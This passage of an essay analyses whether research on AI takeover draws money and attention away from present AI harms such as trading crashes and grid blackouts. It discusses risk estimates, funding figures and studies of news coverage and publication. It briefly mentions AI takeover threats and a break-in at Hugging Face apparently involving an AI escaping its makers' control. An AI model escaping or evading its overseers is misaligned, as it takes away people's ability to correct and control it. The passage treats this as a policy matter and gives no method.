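For AI, much depends on which probability is compared with the threshold. A 5 percent risk of takeover is far too large to ignore, while a single project's 6.25 in a billion would fall below almost any threshold. It makes more sense to judge the whole effort, because the chance that trimming one particular tree prevents a blackout would also fall below the threshold, and utilities should obviously trim trees. If all the research on takeover could together cut the risk from 5 percent to 4, funding it isn't like paying the mugger. The objection does apply to someone who thinks the whole field has only one chance in a trillion of mattering and who relies on huge numbers of future people to justify the cost.

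### Preferring known odds

Some supporters of the priority argument may dislike gambling on unknown odds, a preference Daniel Ellsberg described in 1961. Many people would rather bet on drawing a red ball from an urn with 50 red and 50 black balls than from one with an unknown mixture, and they feel the same way about betting on black. The unknown urn can't have too few of both colors, so they must be avoiding the uncertainty itself.

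This seems to favour grid safety, but it can also favour work on preventing takeover. A cautious person might judge each option by how well it does in the worst plausible case. Suppose the risk of a deadly takeover is between 1 and 30 percent, and a project would remove a millionth of that risk. The project saves 80 lives in expectation if the risk is 1 percent and 2,400 if it is 30 percent. The cautious person assumes the 30 percent risk and so chooses the takeover project over saving 50 lives on the grid. People buy fire insurance for a similar reason, without knowing the odds of a fire.

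If the same person also thinks the project might increase the risk by a millionth, the worst case includes 2,400 extra deaths, and grid safety is the better choice. The priority argument usually appeals to uncertainty about how large the risk is, but caution about that supports work on takeover. The argument would be stronger if it appealed to uncertainty about whether the research helps, because that gives a cautious person a reason not to do the work.

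### Do people harmed now have a stronger claim?

Another reason to put present harm first is that its victims are real people. Most of us feel a stronger duty to a trapped miner than to the unknown person whom better safety equipment would save next year.

However, the people saved by grid research are also unknown. Nobody can say which patients will die in the next blackout, and most of them can't be identified even afterwards. If the estimate of 167 excess deaths in Spain is right, about 160 of them are known only from the difference between the number of deaths recorded and the number a model predicted. An identifiable victim may have a claim to compensation from whoever caused the blackout, but that is a reason for prosecutions and payments, not for research.

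A better version of the argument concerns how a risk is spread across people. Some philosophers think we should compare individuals' claims one at a time instead of adding them up. Suppose the 50 lives that the grid project saves all come from a group of 500,000 people who rely on electrical medical equipment at home. The project lowers each member's risk of death by 1 in 10,000. The equivalent takeover project lowers everybody's risk by 6.25 in a billion. The two projects save the same expected number of lives, but the grid project reduces each patient's risk by 16,000 times as much as the takeover project reduces anyone's.

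That seems a good reason to break a tie in favour of the patients. As an absolute rule it goes too far, because we would have to choose the grid project even if the other one cut everybody's risk by one in a million. We would then save 50 people in expectation instead of 8,000, just because the 8,000 were spread over the whole world. A moderate view would give extra weight to concentrated risks without ignoring the totals, though how much extra is a moral question that can't be settled with blackout statistics.

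### How much the future counts

So far the calculation has included only people alive now. Longtermists, who focus on humanity's long-term future, also count everyone who could live later. Bostrom made the standard argument in 2013. If the Earth stays habitable for a billion years and supports a billion people at a time, each living for a century, there could be 10 million billion (10^16) future lives. Cutting the risk of extinction by one in a hundred million would then save 100 million lives in expectation.

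Hilary Greaves and William MacAskill applied similar reasoning to AI in 2021. They supposed that $1 billion of well-targeted safety work would lower existential risk by at least 0.001 percentage points. Even on a restrictive estimate of 10^14 future lives, every $100 would then do as much good as saving 100 people, far more than any grid project could.

The argument depends on the claim that it would be a great loss if future people never existed, and many people reject this. They think we have a duty to make life good for those who will be born, but no duty to make sure that anyone is born. The argument also requires humanity to have a good chance of lasting a very long time if it survives this century.

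In 2023 the philosopher David Thorstad argued that the second requirement conflicts with pessimism about existential risk. Suppose that every century is worth the same amount v and has the same probability r of ending humanity. The expected value of the future is

v × (1 − r) / r

With a 20 percent existential risk per century, the future is worth only four centuries in expectation, whereas Bostrom assumes ten million in his figure. Eliminating this century's risk completely raises the value to five. Removing a fraction f of this century's risk adds f × v, where v is the value of one century, however high the risk is. The gain is at most one century's worth of value because people who survive this century's danger still face the next one's.

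Longtermists usually reply that the risk is high only for now. If humanity gets through this "time of perils", it might be much safer afterwards, perhaps because it has well-controlled AI to protect it or has spread to other planets. Surviving this century would then be worth vastly more than if the risk stayed high. Thorstad thinks this claim needs better support than it has, because the risk would have to fall soon, fall very low and stay there for an extremely long time.

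Thorstad's argument is persuasive against the largest numbers, and it removes the excuse for funding anything that has the slightest chance of helping. But it helps the case for putting present-day risks first less than it might seem, because a single century still contains billions of people. Removing a millionth of this century's risk would be worth a millionth of that century, or thousands of lives.

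### Counting only people alive today

In *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, Shulman and Thornley argue that governments can justify spending to prevent catastrophes without longtermism. They think a government that took the longtermist argument seriously would have to cut pensions and medical care to pay for things like underground colonies that could restart civilisation, and that voters would never accept this.

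Shulman and Thornley use standard cost-benefit analysis. US agencies value safety measures by how much people will pay to lower their own risk of death, roughly $7 million to $16.5 million per life saved. They define a global catastrophe as one that kills at least 5 billion people, and combine existing estimates for AI, engineered pandemics and nuclear war into a risk of about 1.85 percent over the next decade. That gives the average American about a 1 percent chance of dying this way, roughly ten times the risk of dying in a car accident.

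Their proposed measures cost up to $400 billion over ten years. They assume that this lowers the risk of catastrophe by 0.1 percentage points, which would save about 181,500 American lives in expectation. At $7 million each, those lives are worth $1.27 trillion, or $646 billion after discounting at 7 percent a year for ten years because the benefits come later. About 80 percent of the benefit goes to Americans who are already alive, so the measures are worth the cost even counting only them. With assumptions they consider more realistic, the benefits are over 20 times the cost.

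The weak point is the estimate that the measures would reduce the risk by 0.1 percentage points. Shulman and Thornley defend it by imagining many worlds consistent with what we know, and they find it plausible that the measures would prevent a catastrophe in at least one in 1,000 of them. That is an honest statement of their opinion, but it isn't evidence. On their cautious figures, the measures aren't worth the money if they reduce the risk by less than about 0.06 percentage points.

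The argument is also not mainly about AI. They allow at most $10 billion of the $400 billion for AI safety and governance, and most of the rest goes to preventing pandemics, where they can also cite the known cost of COVID-19. By their valuation, $10 billion for AI would pay for itself if it lowered the risk by about 1.5 in 100,000. Someone who accepts everything else in the paper could reasonably doubt that the money would lower it that much.

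Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, considers AI alone. If a life is valued at $10 million, avoiding a 1 percent risk of death is worth $100,000 to each American, more than a year's economic output per person. He also notes that the US gave up nearly 4 percent of its output during the pandemic in response to a mortality risk of about 0.3 percent, though he doesn't claim this was the right amount.

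In his model, AI poses a single risk of extinction at the end of a period, and spending x beforehand lowers it:

risk = (1 − φ) × δ0 + φ × δ0 × e^(−αx)

δ0 is the risk if nobody spends anything, φ is the share of that risk that money could remove, and α is how effective the money is (this α is unrelated to the blackout exponent). In the baseline case, the risk is 1 percent after ten years, money can remove at most half of it, and spending a whole year's output would achieve half of that possible reduction. The table shows what share of its output a society should spend each year. Every row except the last assumes that the society cares only about people alive now.

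| Assumptions | Best annual spending (share of output) |
|---|---|
| Baseline | 15.8% |
| Risk of 0.5% instead of 1% | 8.3% |
| A year's output achieves 20% of the possible reduction | 7.2% |
| Money can remove at most 20% of the risk | 5.9% |
| Baseline, plus one future generation as large as today's population | 29.5% |

Jones also ran 10 million simulations with randomly chosen assumptions. The best amount to spend averaged 8.1 percent of output, and it was at least 1 percent, or around $850 per American per year, in about two-thirds of the simulations. But in a third of them it was zero, because the risk was very small or the money achieved very little. Making the money five times less effective than in the baseline is enough to reduce the best amount to zero.

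Jones had no data on how well such spending works, so he chose a wide range of values. His formula also assumes that more spending always lowers the risk. The simulations show that a society of selfish people should spend a lot on safety if that spending works even moderately well. Because they rest on these assumptions, they don't solve the measurement problem in the simple comparison of two projects. Gilson (2026) quotes Jones as saying that he can't tell us exactly what the right number is.

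The same method can justify spending on the grid. At $10 million a life, the 90 deaths from New York's 2003 blackout come to $900 million. A $100 million project with a one-in-five chance of preventing a similar blackout would be worth $180 million for the lives alone. A government following cost-benefit analysis might well fund both kinds of work and take the money from something else.

### Where the next million does most good

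When money is short, it shouldn't automatically go to the larger problem. What matters is how much good the next million dollars would do, on top of the money already being spent. Effective altruists, who try to find the ways of helping that do the most good for a given sum, usually break this down into scale, tractability and neglectedness:

good per extra dollar = (good done by solving 1% of the problem) × (share solved by 1% more money) × (increase in funding from one extra dollar, in percent)

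Scale is how much good solving part of the problem would do. Tractability is how much progress extra effort brings. Neglectedness is how little money the problem already gets for its size, which makes each extra dollar a proportionally larger increase.

Suppose that solving 1 percent of a large problem saves 1,000 lives, and solving 1 percent of a small one saves 50. The large problem already gets $1 billion a year and the small one $10 million. In both cases, 10 percent more money solves 1 percent of the problem. An extra $1 million increases funding for the large problem by 0.1 percent, which saves 10 lives, and for the small one by 10 percent, which saves 50. The small problem is the better choice until its funding reaches about $50 million, when the next million would save about 10 lives for either problem.

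Those who would put present-day risks first may be right that blackouts do more certain harm, and their opponents may be right that extinction would be worse, but neither point is enough to decide where the next grant should go.

The formula has its own weaknesses. A problem may be neglected because experts have looked at it and found nothing useful to do. Extra money also doesn't always bring smoothly diminishing returns. Half a shunt reactor absorbs no reactive power, and a new research field may achieve little until it has enough people to check each other's work. How neglected a problem looks also depends on what counts as work on it. If a utility's tree trimming counts as work on blackouts, then blackouts hardly look neglected, but research on how AI data centres behave during a voltage dip might still look neglected.

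Tree trimming also isn't paid for with research money. Where the remedy is already known, as it mostly was in Ohio and Spain, a million dollars spent on correcting protection settings could save more lives than a million spent on studying them. The priority argument is about where research should go, so blackout deaths are a reason for more research on grids only if people don't yet know how to prevent them.

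## Does talk of extinction draw attention away from present harm?

The fourth premise of the priority argument is that work on long-term risk diverts attention and resources from present harm. The effects on attention and money need separate tests, because people can worry about a problem without anyone paying for work on it.

The claim that talk of extinction draws attention away from present harms means that those harms would get more attention if people talked less about extinction. Heavy coverage of extinction isn't enough to show this, because those stories might have replaced ones about celebrities rather than ones about biased software. Rising concern about present harms doesn't refute the claim either, since concern might have risen faster without the talk of extinction.

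Critics who say that talk of extinction draws attention away from present harm mean at least four things. Members of the public might worry less about job losses after hearing about extinction. Journalists might cover present harms less, and lawmakers might spend less time on them. AI companies might talk about distant dangers to avoid rules on what they sell today. Any of these could be true without the others.

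### Where the claim comes from

The claim is older than ChatGPT. Kate Crawford called superintelligence a distraction in 2016, and some of the experts interviewed for *Expert views about missing AI narratives*, published in August 2022, thought stories about superintelligence might draw attention away from pressing current issues.

Most of the well-known statements date from 2023. That March, Elon Musk and others signed an open letter calling for a pause in AI development, and in May Geoffrey Hinton left Google to speak freely about the dangers. Mittelstadt and Wachter (2023), of the Oxford Internet Institute, responded that people should recognise "when sci-fi is dressed up as science" and concentrate on today's problems. At the end of May, leading scientists and company heads signed a statement that put extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war.

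The journal Nature replied in June with an editorial, *Stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today*. It argued that the image of an all-powerful machine encourages countries to race to build one, which attracts investment and weakens the case for regulating the industry. It also argued that this image lets a narrow group of executives and technologists dominate the debate. The same month, the AI researcher Timnit Gebru questioned the credibility of people who had praised AI's potential, invested heavily in it and then started warning about it.

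Other critics blamed longtermism. According to Schneier on Security's *AI Risks* (2023), a dogmatic longtermist would sacrifice the well-being of people today to prevent a prophesied extinction. The philosopher Émile Torres, a former longtermist, has made similar criticisms.

Richards and colleagues were among the few of these critics to explain how the distraction works. They argued that people and institutions have limited attention and take cues from each other about where to direct it, so a whole society can end up focusing on the same thing. That is plausible, but it leaves open what people would otherwise have paid attention to. Talk of extinction might even lead someone who had never thought about AI to read about its other dangers.

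### Three experiments with headlines

The best evidence on public concern comes from Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*. They ran three online experiments on separate groups of people between February and June 2024, with 3,000 Americans in the first, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons in the second, and 4,800 Americans in the third.

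Participants in three of the groups read five headlines, each with a short opening text. The headlines were about existential threats for one group, immediate dangers for another and benefits for the third. A control group read none. The headlines came from real news stories, which ChatGPT had rewritten in the style of the New York Times so that differences in tone wouldn't affect the answers.

Participants then rated whether AI could cause various existential risks, immediate risks and benefits, how likely each was within ten years, and how large its impact would be. The headlines about existential threats increased belief that AI could cause such outcomes by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and 0.25 in the third. The table shows how the same headlines affected views of immediate risks, compared with the control group.

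| Question about immediate risks | Experiment | Scale | Change | Adjusted p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capability | 1 | 1–5 | +0.18 | Under 0.01 |
| Capability | 3 | 1–5 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| Capability | 3 | 1–10 | +0.14 | 0.56 |
| Likelihood | 2 | 1–10 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
| Likelihood | 3 | 1–10 | +0.07 | 0.71 |
| Impact | 2 | 1–10 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
| Impact | 3 | 1–10 | +0.11 | 0.67 |

A p-value is the probability of seeing a change at least this large if the headlines made no difference. Researchers usually treat a change as real if its p-value is below 0.05. But Hoes and Gilardi had registered 69 hypotheses in advance, and about three would pass that test by chance alone, so they adjusted the p-values upwards.

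If extinction headlines distracted people, the changes should be negative. Six of the seven are positive, though only the first is clearly more than chance. The exception, a drop of 0.42 points in the second experiment, narrowly missed the usual threshold for significance. It didn't reappear in the third, which had more participants and asked each of them to rate every statement instead of just one. The unadjusted p-values imply that the third experiment can't rule out a drop of up to about 0.2 points on the ten-point scale for likelihood or impact, so any distraction is probably small.

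Participants in every group thought AI more capable of causing immediate harms than existential ones, and more likely to cause them.

These experiments provide little evidence about budgets or legislation. Each person read five headlines once, which is very different from years of news coverage. Participants could also rate job losses and extinction 8 out of 10 each, whereas a parliamentary committee with time for only one hearing has to choose between them. Hoes and Gilardi did measure some outcomes closer to politics, such as whether people signed a petition for responsible AI, but they tested the distraction claim only on capability, likelihood and impact. Hoes said only that discussion of long-term risks doesn't "automatically" come at the expense of present ones, according to the University of Zurich's *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios*.

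### Which warnings move people to act

For *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (2025), Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues asked 1,063 Americans in October 2025 to choose between messages about AI. They tested 18 messages, three on each of six themes: jobs, children, inequality, mental health, weapons of mass destruction and existential risk. Each person answered 15 questions. Each question showed four random messages, and the person chose the ones most and least likely to make them act, for example by signing a petition.

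Of the six themes, jobs scored highest, followed by children, and existential risk came last, though it rose to fourth among people aged 18 to 24. Each theme had only three messages, so one badly worded message can lower a whole theme's score. This seems to have happened to mental health, mainly because of one line about an AI therapist that made someone doubt what was real.

Google searches show a similar pattern. Searches for "AI extinction" peaked around the May 2023 statement but stayed very low overall. Searches for "AI regulation" were close to zero until August 2025, when the press reported on the suicide of a 16-year-old who had confided in a chatbot.

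If warnings of extinction interest so few people, they can't be taking much public attention from anything else. Politicians could still be distracted, since they hear from experts and lobbyists as well as voters. The evidence also predates the break-in at Hugging Face, which may have made an AI system escaping its makers' control seem more plausible.

Trippenbach and colleagues worry about catastrophic risks. They recommend campaigning on jobs and children because they hope public anger about these issues will lead to safety tests and independent audits that also guard against catastrophe. If campaigners take this advice, fear of extinction will bring more attention to present harms. Trippenbach and colleagues admit that the plan could stall at small measures such as parental controls for chatbots.

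### What the news covers

Two studies by the same team measured news coverage between January 2022 and October 2024. The larger study, *Global Perspectives of AI Risks and Harms* (Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos, 2025), examined 16,312 English-language articles from 27 countries that reported some harm from AI. About half mentioned risks to society, such as job losses and political manipulation, and a third mentioned legal problems such as discrimination and loss of privacy. Only 7 percent mentioned existential risk.

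That makes it hard to argue that extinction took over the news, though the averages could hide a trade-off. If extinction stories replaced others, places with more of them should have less coverage of present harms. Africa and the Middle East fit this pattern. Africa had the smallest share of articles on existential risk and the largest on risks to society, while the Middle East had 9 percent on existential risk and the smallest share on risks to society. But Europe also had 9 percent on existential risk, and its coverage of social, legal and psychological harms was above the world average. Regions differ in many other ways, so these comparisons are weak evidence. The categories are also rough, because a language model sorted the articles and, in a check of 1,060 summaries, put about one in seven into a plainly wrong category.

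### Laws and summits

In *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025) restate the distraction argument as a formal argument with two premises. The first is that talk of existential risk has four effects, listed below. The second is that if it has these effects, it distracts from present harm. For each effect, they ask whether it exists, whether talk of existential risk caused it and whether it would lead to distraction.

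| Supposed effect | Their main reply |
|---|---|
| More hype and investment | ChatGPT is a simpler explanation for both the investment and the fear |
| Executives dominate policy debates and push for self-regulation | Executives have always had influence, and tobacco and energy companies used it to play risks down |
| Companies steer discussion towards the future | Companies react quickly to present harms that damage their brands, as Google did when its Gemini model produced inaccurate historical images |
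| Politicians write laws for future AI | Recent laws and orders mostly address present harms |

They also reject the second premise, because the total amount of attention isn't always fixed. They accept that some trade-offs exist but conclude that the distraction argument is largely unsupported. One author works at the Future of Life Institute, which organised the March 2023 letter, so they aren't neutral, but their examples are easy to check.

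The best examples of present harms getting attention despite talk of extinction concern politicians. President Biden's executive order of October 2023 came after months of such talk, yet it covered bias, fraud, disinformation and job losses. In 2024 the governor of California signed several bills against deepfakes and vetoed one on catastrophic risks from the largest AI models. Talk of extinction may still have drawn some attention away from present harms, since lawmakers also had to debate the vetoed bill, and nobody knows what they would have done with that time.

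The clearest example on the other side is the AI Safety Summit that Britain held in November 2023. Three of its four round tables on risk dealt with subjects related to existential risk, and the fourth had to cover democracy, human rights and fairness together. The organisers said that other international processes and national governments could handle present harms better. Swoboda and colleagues compare this to a climate summit that leaves air pollution to national governments. Dividing the work this way is reasonable if governments then do their part, but someone who wanted to keep present harms off the agenda could make the same argument. But without the fear of extinction, there might have been no summit, and so no session on fairness.

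*How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition* reports that a House of Lords committee called apocalyptic fears about AI exaggerated and warned that they must not distract policymakers from more immediate issues.

Swoboda and colleagues also cite a 2023 analysis that looked for crowding out in public data. It covered new policies, Google searches, AI ethics researchers' Twitter followings, grants to ethics organisations, and whether climate change had distracted people from other environmental problems. Searches for "AI ethics" and "algorithmic bias" rose after the spring of 2023, and several of these researchers gained followers faster than before.

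But interest in all AI topics was growing then, which could hide a distraction. The author tried to correct for this with a statistical model of searches since January 2022. In the model, more interest in existential risk went with slightly less interest in copyright and AI ethics, slightly more in some ethics organisations and researchers, and no clear change in most other topics. The author admitted that the model probably left out other influences. The model also covered less than a year after existential risk became a big story, and most laws take longer than that to pass.

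Arvind Narayanan, co-author of *AI as Normal Technology* and a critic of the takeover argument, used to claim that talk of extinction distracts from present harm. He had dropped the claim more than a year before Hoes and Gilardi's paper came out, and when it did, he said publicly that he had been wrong. In his view, AI safety and AI ethics campaigners had often benefited from each other's efforts since the 2023 executive order, even though they were generally unwilling to work together. This is one person's judgement, but he had no obvious reason to concede the point.

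### Whether companies benefit

The accusation against companies takes two forms that seem to conflict. Nature's editorial suggests that talk of doomsday weakens the case for regulating the industry. *Is Avoiding Extinction from AI Really an Urgent Priority?* (2023) argues instead that industry leaders want regulation, because rules against future rogue systems would cement their power. Both could be true if companies welcome rules about hypothetical machines and resist rules about existing products. Showing this would require comparing what companies say about extinction with what they lobby for on issues such as bias and privacy, which neither Swoboda and colleagues nor the critics they answer do.

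Companies can also use the distraction argument. In November 2023 Nick Clegg, then Meta's president of global affairs, warned that speculative predictions could crowd out more immediate challenges. Meta had good commercial reasons to oppose restrictions on advanced models. Complaints about extinction warnings can therefore serve a company's interests, just as the warnings can.

### Do crashes and blackouts compete for the same attention?

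None of this research measured attention to market crashes or blackouts. The immediate risks in Hoes and Gilardi's experiments were harms such as bias, misinformation and job losses, and none of Trippenbach and colleagues' 18 messages was about markets or power grids. The 27-country news study mentions distorted prices in high-frequency trading only as an example of a risk to society. The researchers had a category for disruption of services, but left it out of their counts because the language model couldn't reliably enough identify the wider group it belonged to. *Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media* (Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos, 2025), their six-country study, puts ordinary system failures in the same category as AI escaping human control. An article about a faulty trading program and one about the end of humanity would both count towards the 20 percent of US articles in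 that category.

Talk of extinction may draw less attention away from trading crashes and grid failures than from bias or misinformation. A blackout affecting 50 million people would make the news without AI campaigners. Many people wouldn't think of it as an AI story, so a newspaper that ran fewer articles on extinction would have no particular reason to run more on voltage control.

Specialised regulators also do much of the important work. FERC and NERC kept moving towards mandatory standards for data centres throughout the second half of 2026, while AI companies were reporting repeated break-ins. The engineers who write these standards don't normally work on superintelligence. Still, nobody knows whether the regulators would have moved faster in a quieter year.

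In finance, worry about advanced AI may even have increased attention to present-day risks. The speed of AI progress partly prompted Breeden's warning about trading agents. It is also a main reason people fear a takeover, so the same news can draw attention to both problems.

Distraction is more likely in a legislature, where the same few members may deal with everything labelled AI. A hearing on rogue agents could easily replace one on data centres. But most legislatures have committees for energy and finance, and campaigners who want action on crashes and blackouts might do better to approach those committees than to ask others to stop talking about extinction.

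## How research money, people and papers are divided

Research money is easier to trace than attention because someone has to authorize it. If work on AI takeover crowds out research on trading crashes and blackouts, there should be resources that the first gained and the second lost.

Research on present-day AI risks and research on existential ones can compete for the same money, people or space. A government agency with a fixed budget might fund a project on controlling AI agents and turn down one on grid control. A researcher who could work on either might choose AI takeover. A conference with limited space might accept a paper on one and reject a paper on the other, or a funder might change its mind about what matters and let its old grants run out. One kind of work could hold back the other this way even if both are growing, but it's hard to see how it could if they draw on separate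 resources.

### Who pays for what

Electricity customers pay through their bills for most of the work that keeps a grid reliable, such as trimming trees and replacing relays. They also pay for NERC, through charges on the companies that supply them. Trading firms pay for their own pre-trade limits, and Congress sets the budgets of the US market regulators, which for 2024 were about $2.1 billion for the SEC and $365 million for the CFTC. Philanthropists and AI companies fund much of the research on AI takeover. If the philanthropists stopped funding it, utilities would not have more money for grid equipment such as shunt reactors.

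The philanthropic money is growing fast. The largest funder is Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, which gives away mainly the fortune of Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and his wife Cari Tuna. In *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity*, Coefficient Giving reports that it committed $168 million in 2024 and $351 million in 2025 to technical AI safety, security and "fieldbuilding", which includes training and recruiting people. It expects to commit over $1 billion in 2026. In August 2026 it committed $352 million, slightly more than in all of 2025.

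Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026) lists 13 funders, including Manifund itself, with figures updated to 1 November.

| Funder | Given to AI safety in 2025 | Expected in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | $409 million | $1 billion |
| OpenAI Foundation | None | $250 million |
| Longview Philanthropy | $60 million | $200 million |
| Macroscopic | $30 million | $100 million |
| Astralis Foundation | No figure | $100 million |
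| Survival and Flourishing Fund | $35 million | $64 million |
| Seven smaller funders | About $32 million | About $138 million |

The columns add up to roughly $570 million and $1.85 billion, but both totals are uncertain. Some money is counted twice because one funder gives it to another, which then grants it out. Coefficient's 2025 figure is higher here than in its own account because Manifund adds up two of Coefficient's public grant lists, one of which covers global catastrophic risks more generally. Longview's $200 million was a target on a hiring page that Longview has since taken down. The OpenAI Foundation's $250 million is an estimate. In June the foundation said it was finalising more than $130 million of grants for "AI resilience", but by November it hadn't published a list of them. That programme also covers biological threats and AI's effects on young people, so some of the money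 may go to present harms.

The totals leave out what AI companies spend on safety themselves and most of what governments spend.

A matching figure for markets and grids is difficult to produce because most of the spending there isn't on research. US utilities spend tens of billions of dollars a year on their networks, mostly on equipment such as poles, wires and transformers. The SEC's budget is about the same size as the philanthropic total for 2026, but much of it pays for policing fraud and checking what companies tell investors. If a utility studied why data centres disconnect, it might well record the work as ordinary engineering. Takeover research gets little money compared with total spending on the grid, but probably far more than research on trading programs that learn.

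### Is takeover research still neglected?

An extra $1 million would have increased philanthropic funding for AI safety by about 0.18 percent in 2025, but only by about 0.05 percent in 2026. If the problem is as large and as tractable as before, then according to the formula for good done per extra dollar, that million now does less than a third as much good as in 2025.

Funders would dispute the last part. Coefficient Giving says many experts now expect transformative AI sooner than they did, possibly within a few years. Researchers also have real misbehaviour to study since the break-in at Hugging Face. Both could justify spending more. But people who supported takeover research mainly because hardly anyone was funding it now need another reason to support it.

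Neither Coefficient nor the Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) seems likely to switch to voltage control if it stops funding AI work, judging by what else each supports. Coefficient's other causes include global health, farm animal welfare and biosecurity, which received $65 million in 2025 and more than $150 million in 2026 by the time of the announcement. *SFF 2025 funding by cause area*, a forum post, put 86 percent of SFF's $34 million in grants that year under AI and 7 percent under biosecurity.

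People who want present suffering to come first have a better complaint about this money than people who want safer grids. Moskovitz's fortune is large but finite, and a dollar that Coefficient spends on AI safety is a dollar it can't spend on bed nets to prevent malaria. Coefficient says it is significantly increasing its giving to global health too, though that doesn't show what global health would have received without the growth in AI. According to Manifund, Coefficient also announced in October that when it invests in AI or biosecurity companies, it will by default donate the shares to the Against Malaria Foundation.

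Philanthropic budgets are also less fixed than they look. The Survival and Flourishing Fund expected to distribute between $14 million and $28 million in its main 2026 round but recommended $63 million. A good proposal about present-day systems needn't have displaced one about AI takeover, since the two donors evidently had more to give.

### People are scarcer than money

*AI safety field growth analysis 2025* estimates that the equivalent of about 600 full-time people work in technical AI safety research and 500 in other AI safety work, such as governance and advocacy. The estimate is based on staff counts at the organisations its author could find. The same author's estimates for 2022 were 300 and 100. One reader objected that the count misses dozens of organisations and is probably much too low.

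The field grew from 400 people to 1,100 in three years, or about 40 percent a year. Philanthropic funding looks set to more than triple in one year. Coefficient Giving says staff time is the main limit on its own work, and that the field has more promising projects than people to do them.

Funders are also short of people to give the money away. *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers* claims that dozens of philanthropists hope to put tens of billions of dollars into AI safety and governance over the next several years, but very few people can find and check the projects. This is a recruitment post for Coefficient's AI teams, so Coefficient has good reason to make the vacancies sound important. But Manifund's figures fit the claim. The 13 funders have the equivalent of about 140 full-time staff for AI safety, which works out at roughly $13 million of grants per person in 2026.

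This makes crowding out more plausible for people than for money. An hour spent checking a proposal on deceptive AI can't be spent on one about trading agents. Some funders don't consider proposals about trading agents at all. Coefficient's Project Tailwind, which pays people to start new AI safety organisations, automatically filters out submissions unrelated to catastrophic risks from AI, so a project on ordinary flash crashes would have trouble getting through.

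Some grants also pay people to change careers. BlueDot Impact, which began as a training organisation, offers up to $200,000 to people who leave other work to work full-time on AI safety or biosecurity. By November BlueDot had made 1,276 grants totalling $9.15 million, an average of about $7,000, so most can't have paid for more than a short project.

Few of the people who move into takeover research are likely to come from the work described in earlier sections. Someone who sets protection relays for a utility can't easily start studying deception in language models, nor could a deception researcher easily take over the relays. Both fields do need specialists in machine learning and computer security. The same researcher could train a program to redirect power around an overloaded line or test whether an AI agent obeys a shutdown command. Coefficient encourages the organisations it funds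 to attract such people with higher salaries, which makes it harder for a university power laboratory to hire them, although AI companies were already competing for them. Coefficient also hopes that some of those companies' staff will leave to start safety projects, so takeover research gains some of its people from the companies building the systems.

### What the paper counts show

Papers are easier to count than people, but the counts depend on the search terms. For *AI Safety for Everyone*, Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh searched two large databases of mainly peer-reviewed work for papers that combined a term for AI or machine learning with a word beginning "safe", "robust" or "align". They found 2,666 papers, then added 117 more by following the citations of 11 influential papers. After reading them, they kept 383 and sorted them by the kind of risk they addressed.

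The largest of the eight groups dealt with noise and outliers, such as wrongly labelled training data. The smallest, on undesirable behaviour, included the few papers that directly discussed existential risk. This is good evidence that people who publish work as AI safety mostly study the faults of ordinary systems. But "robust" is a common word in statistics, so the search was bound to find a lot of work on noisy data. It was also bound to miss much of the work on takeover, which often appears on online forums or in papers that no journal has reviewed. The search ended on 1 November 2023, before most of the funding in the table above existed.

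Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, asked how often AI safety and AI ethics researchers write together. They started with 102,329 papers from 12 conferences between 2020 and 2025. They used a list of 114 safety terms and 102 ethics terms to narrow these to 11,831, then used a language model to remove off-topic papers, which left 6,442.

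| | Safety only | Ethics only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Papers | 2,874 | 2,959 | 609 |
| Authors with at least two papers | 1,233 | 1,003 | 2,328 |

By this count, safety and ethics have almost the same number of papers, so neither has pushed the other out of the conferences. At the nine general conferences on machine learning and language processing, the two fields together made up only about 5 percent of papers, so each competes for space mainly with other topics. Another safety paper there is far more likely to displace one about faster training than one about bias. Competition could be more direct at two smaller conferences devoted to AI ethics and society, where over 90 percent of papers passed the filter for safety and ethics.

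Roytburg and Miller then built a network linking researchers who had written a paper together. Of these links, 83.1 percent were between researchers in the same field. The figure was 73.5 percent for safety researchers and 68.2 percent for ethics researchers.

The overall figure is higher than both of its parts because a link between the two fields counts against each field's percentage but only once in the total. The percentages imply about 2.8 links within safety and 2.1 within ethics for every link between them, so 4.9 of every 5.9 links, or 83 percent, are within a field. This calculation works only if each author belongs to one field, but the table shows that 51 percent of the regular authors have used the vocabulary of both. The 83.1 percent therefore depends heavily on how the calculation treats half the people in the network.

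Another of the study's results makes the gap look smaller. Of all possible pairs of one safety and one ethics researcher, 16.9 percent were connected by a chain of at most five links. With randomly assigned labels, it would have been 21.5 percent, so there is some separation. But only 15 percent of pairs of ethics researchers were that close, so by this measure ethics researchers are slightly further from each other than from safety researchers.

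Roytburg and Miller also warn that contact between the fields depends on a few people, because the best-connected 1 percent of authors lie on 58 percent of the shortest routes between the fields. The figure was still 52.9 percent with randomly shuffled labels, so most of that concentration seems normal for co-author networks.

Even if safety and ethics researchers never wrote papers together, that wouldn't show that one field takes resources from the other. If they had entirely separate skills, employers and funders, they would rarely write together and would have very little to compete for. Co-authorship data also don't show whether they apply for the same grants.

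### Where are the papers on markets and grids?

Both studies were likely to miss research on trading programs and grid controllers. *AI Safety for Everyone* excluded papers whose findings applied only to one narrow use of AI, which would rule out most such work. Roytburg and Miller's list of ethics terms covers four areas of application (healthcare, criminal justice, employment and education) but not finance or energy. They also instructed the language model to reject papers that merely apply AI to another field.

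A paper on trading agents could still be counted if it used general terms such as "reward hacking", but many probably don't. Economists who simulate colluding speculators tend to publish for other economists, and engineers who test grid controllers write for other engineers. Their absence from these counts doesn't mean that AI safety or AI ethics displaced them. The counts also can't be used to measure how much research on markets and grids there is, or whether it has grown more slowly since large sums went into AI safety.

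### Britain's AI institute changes its name

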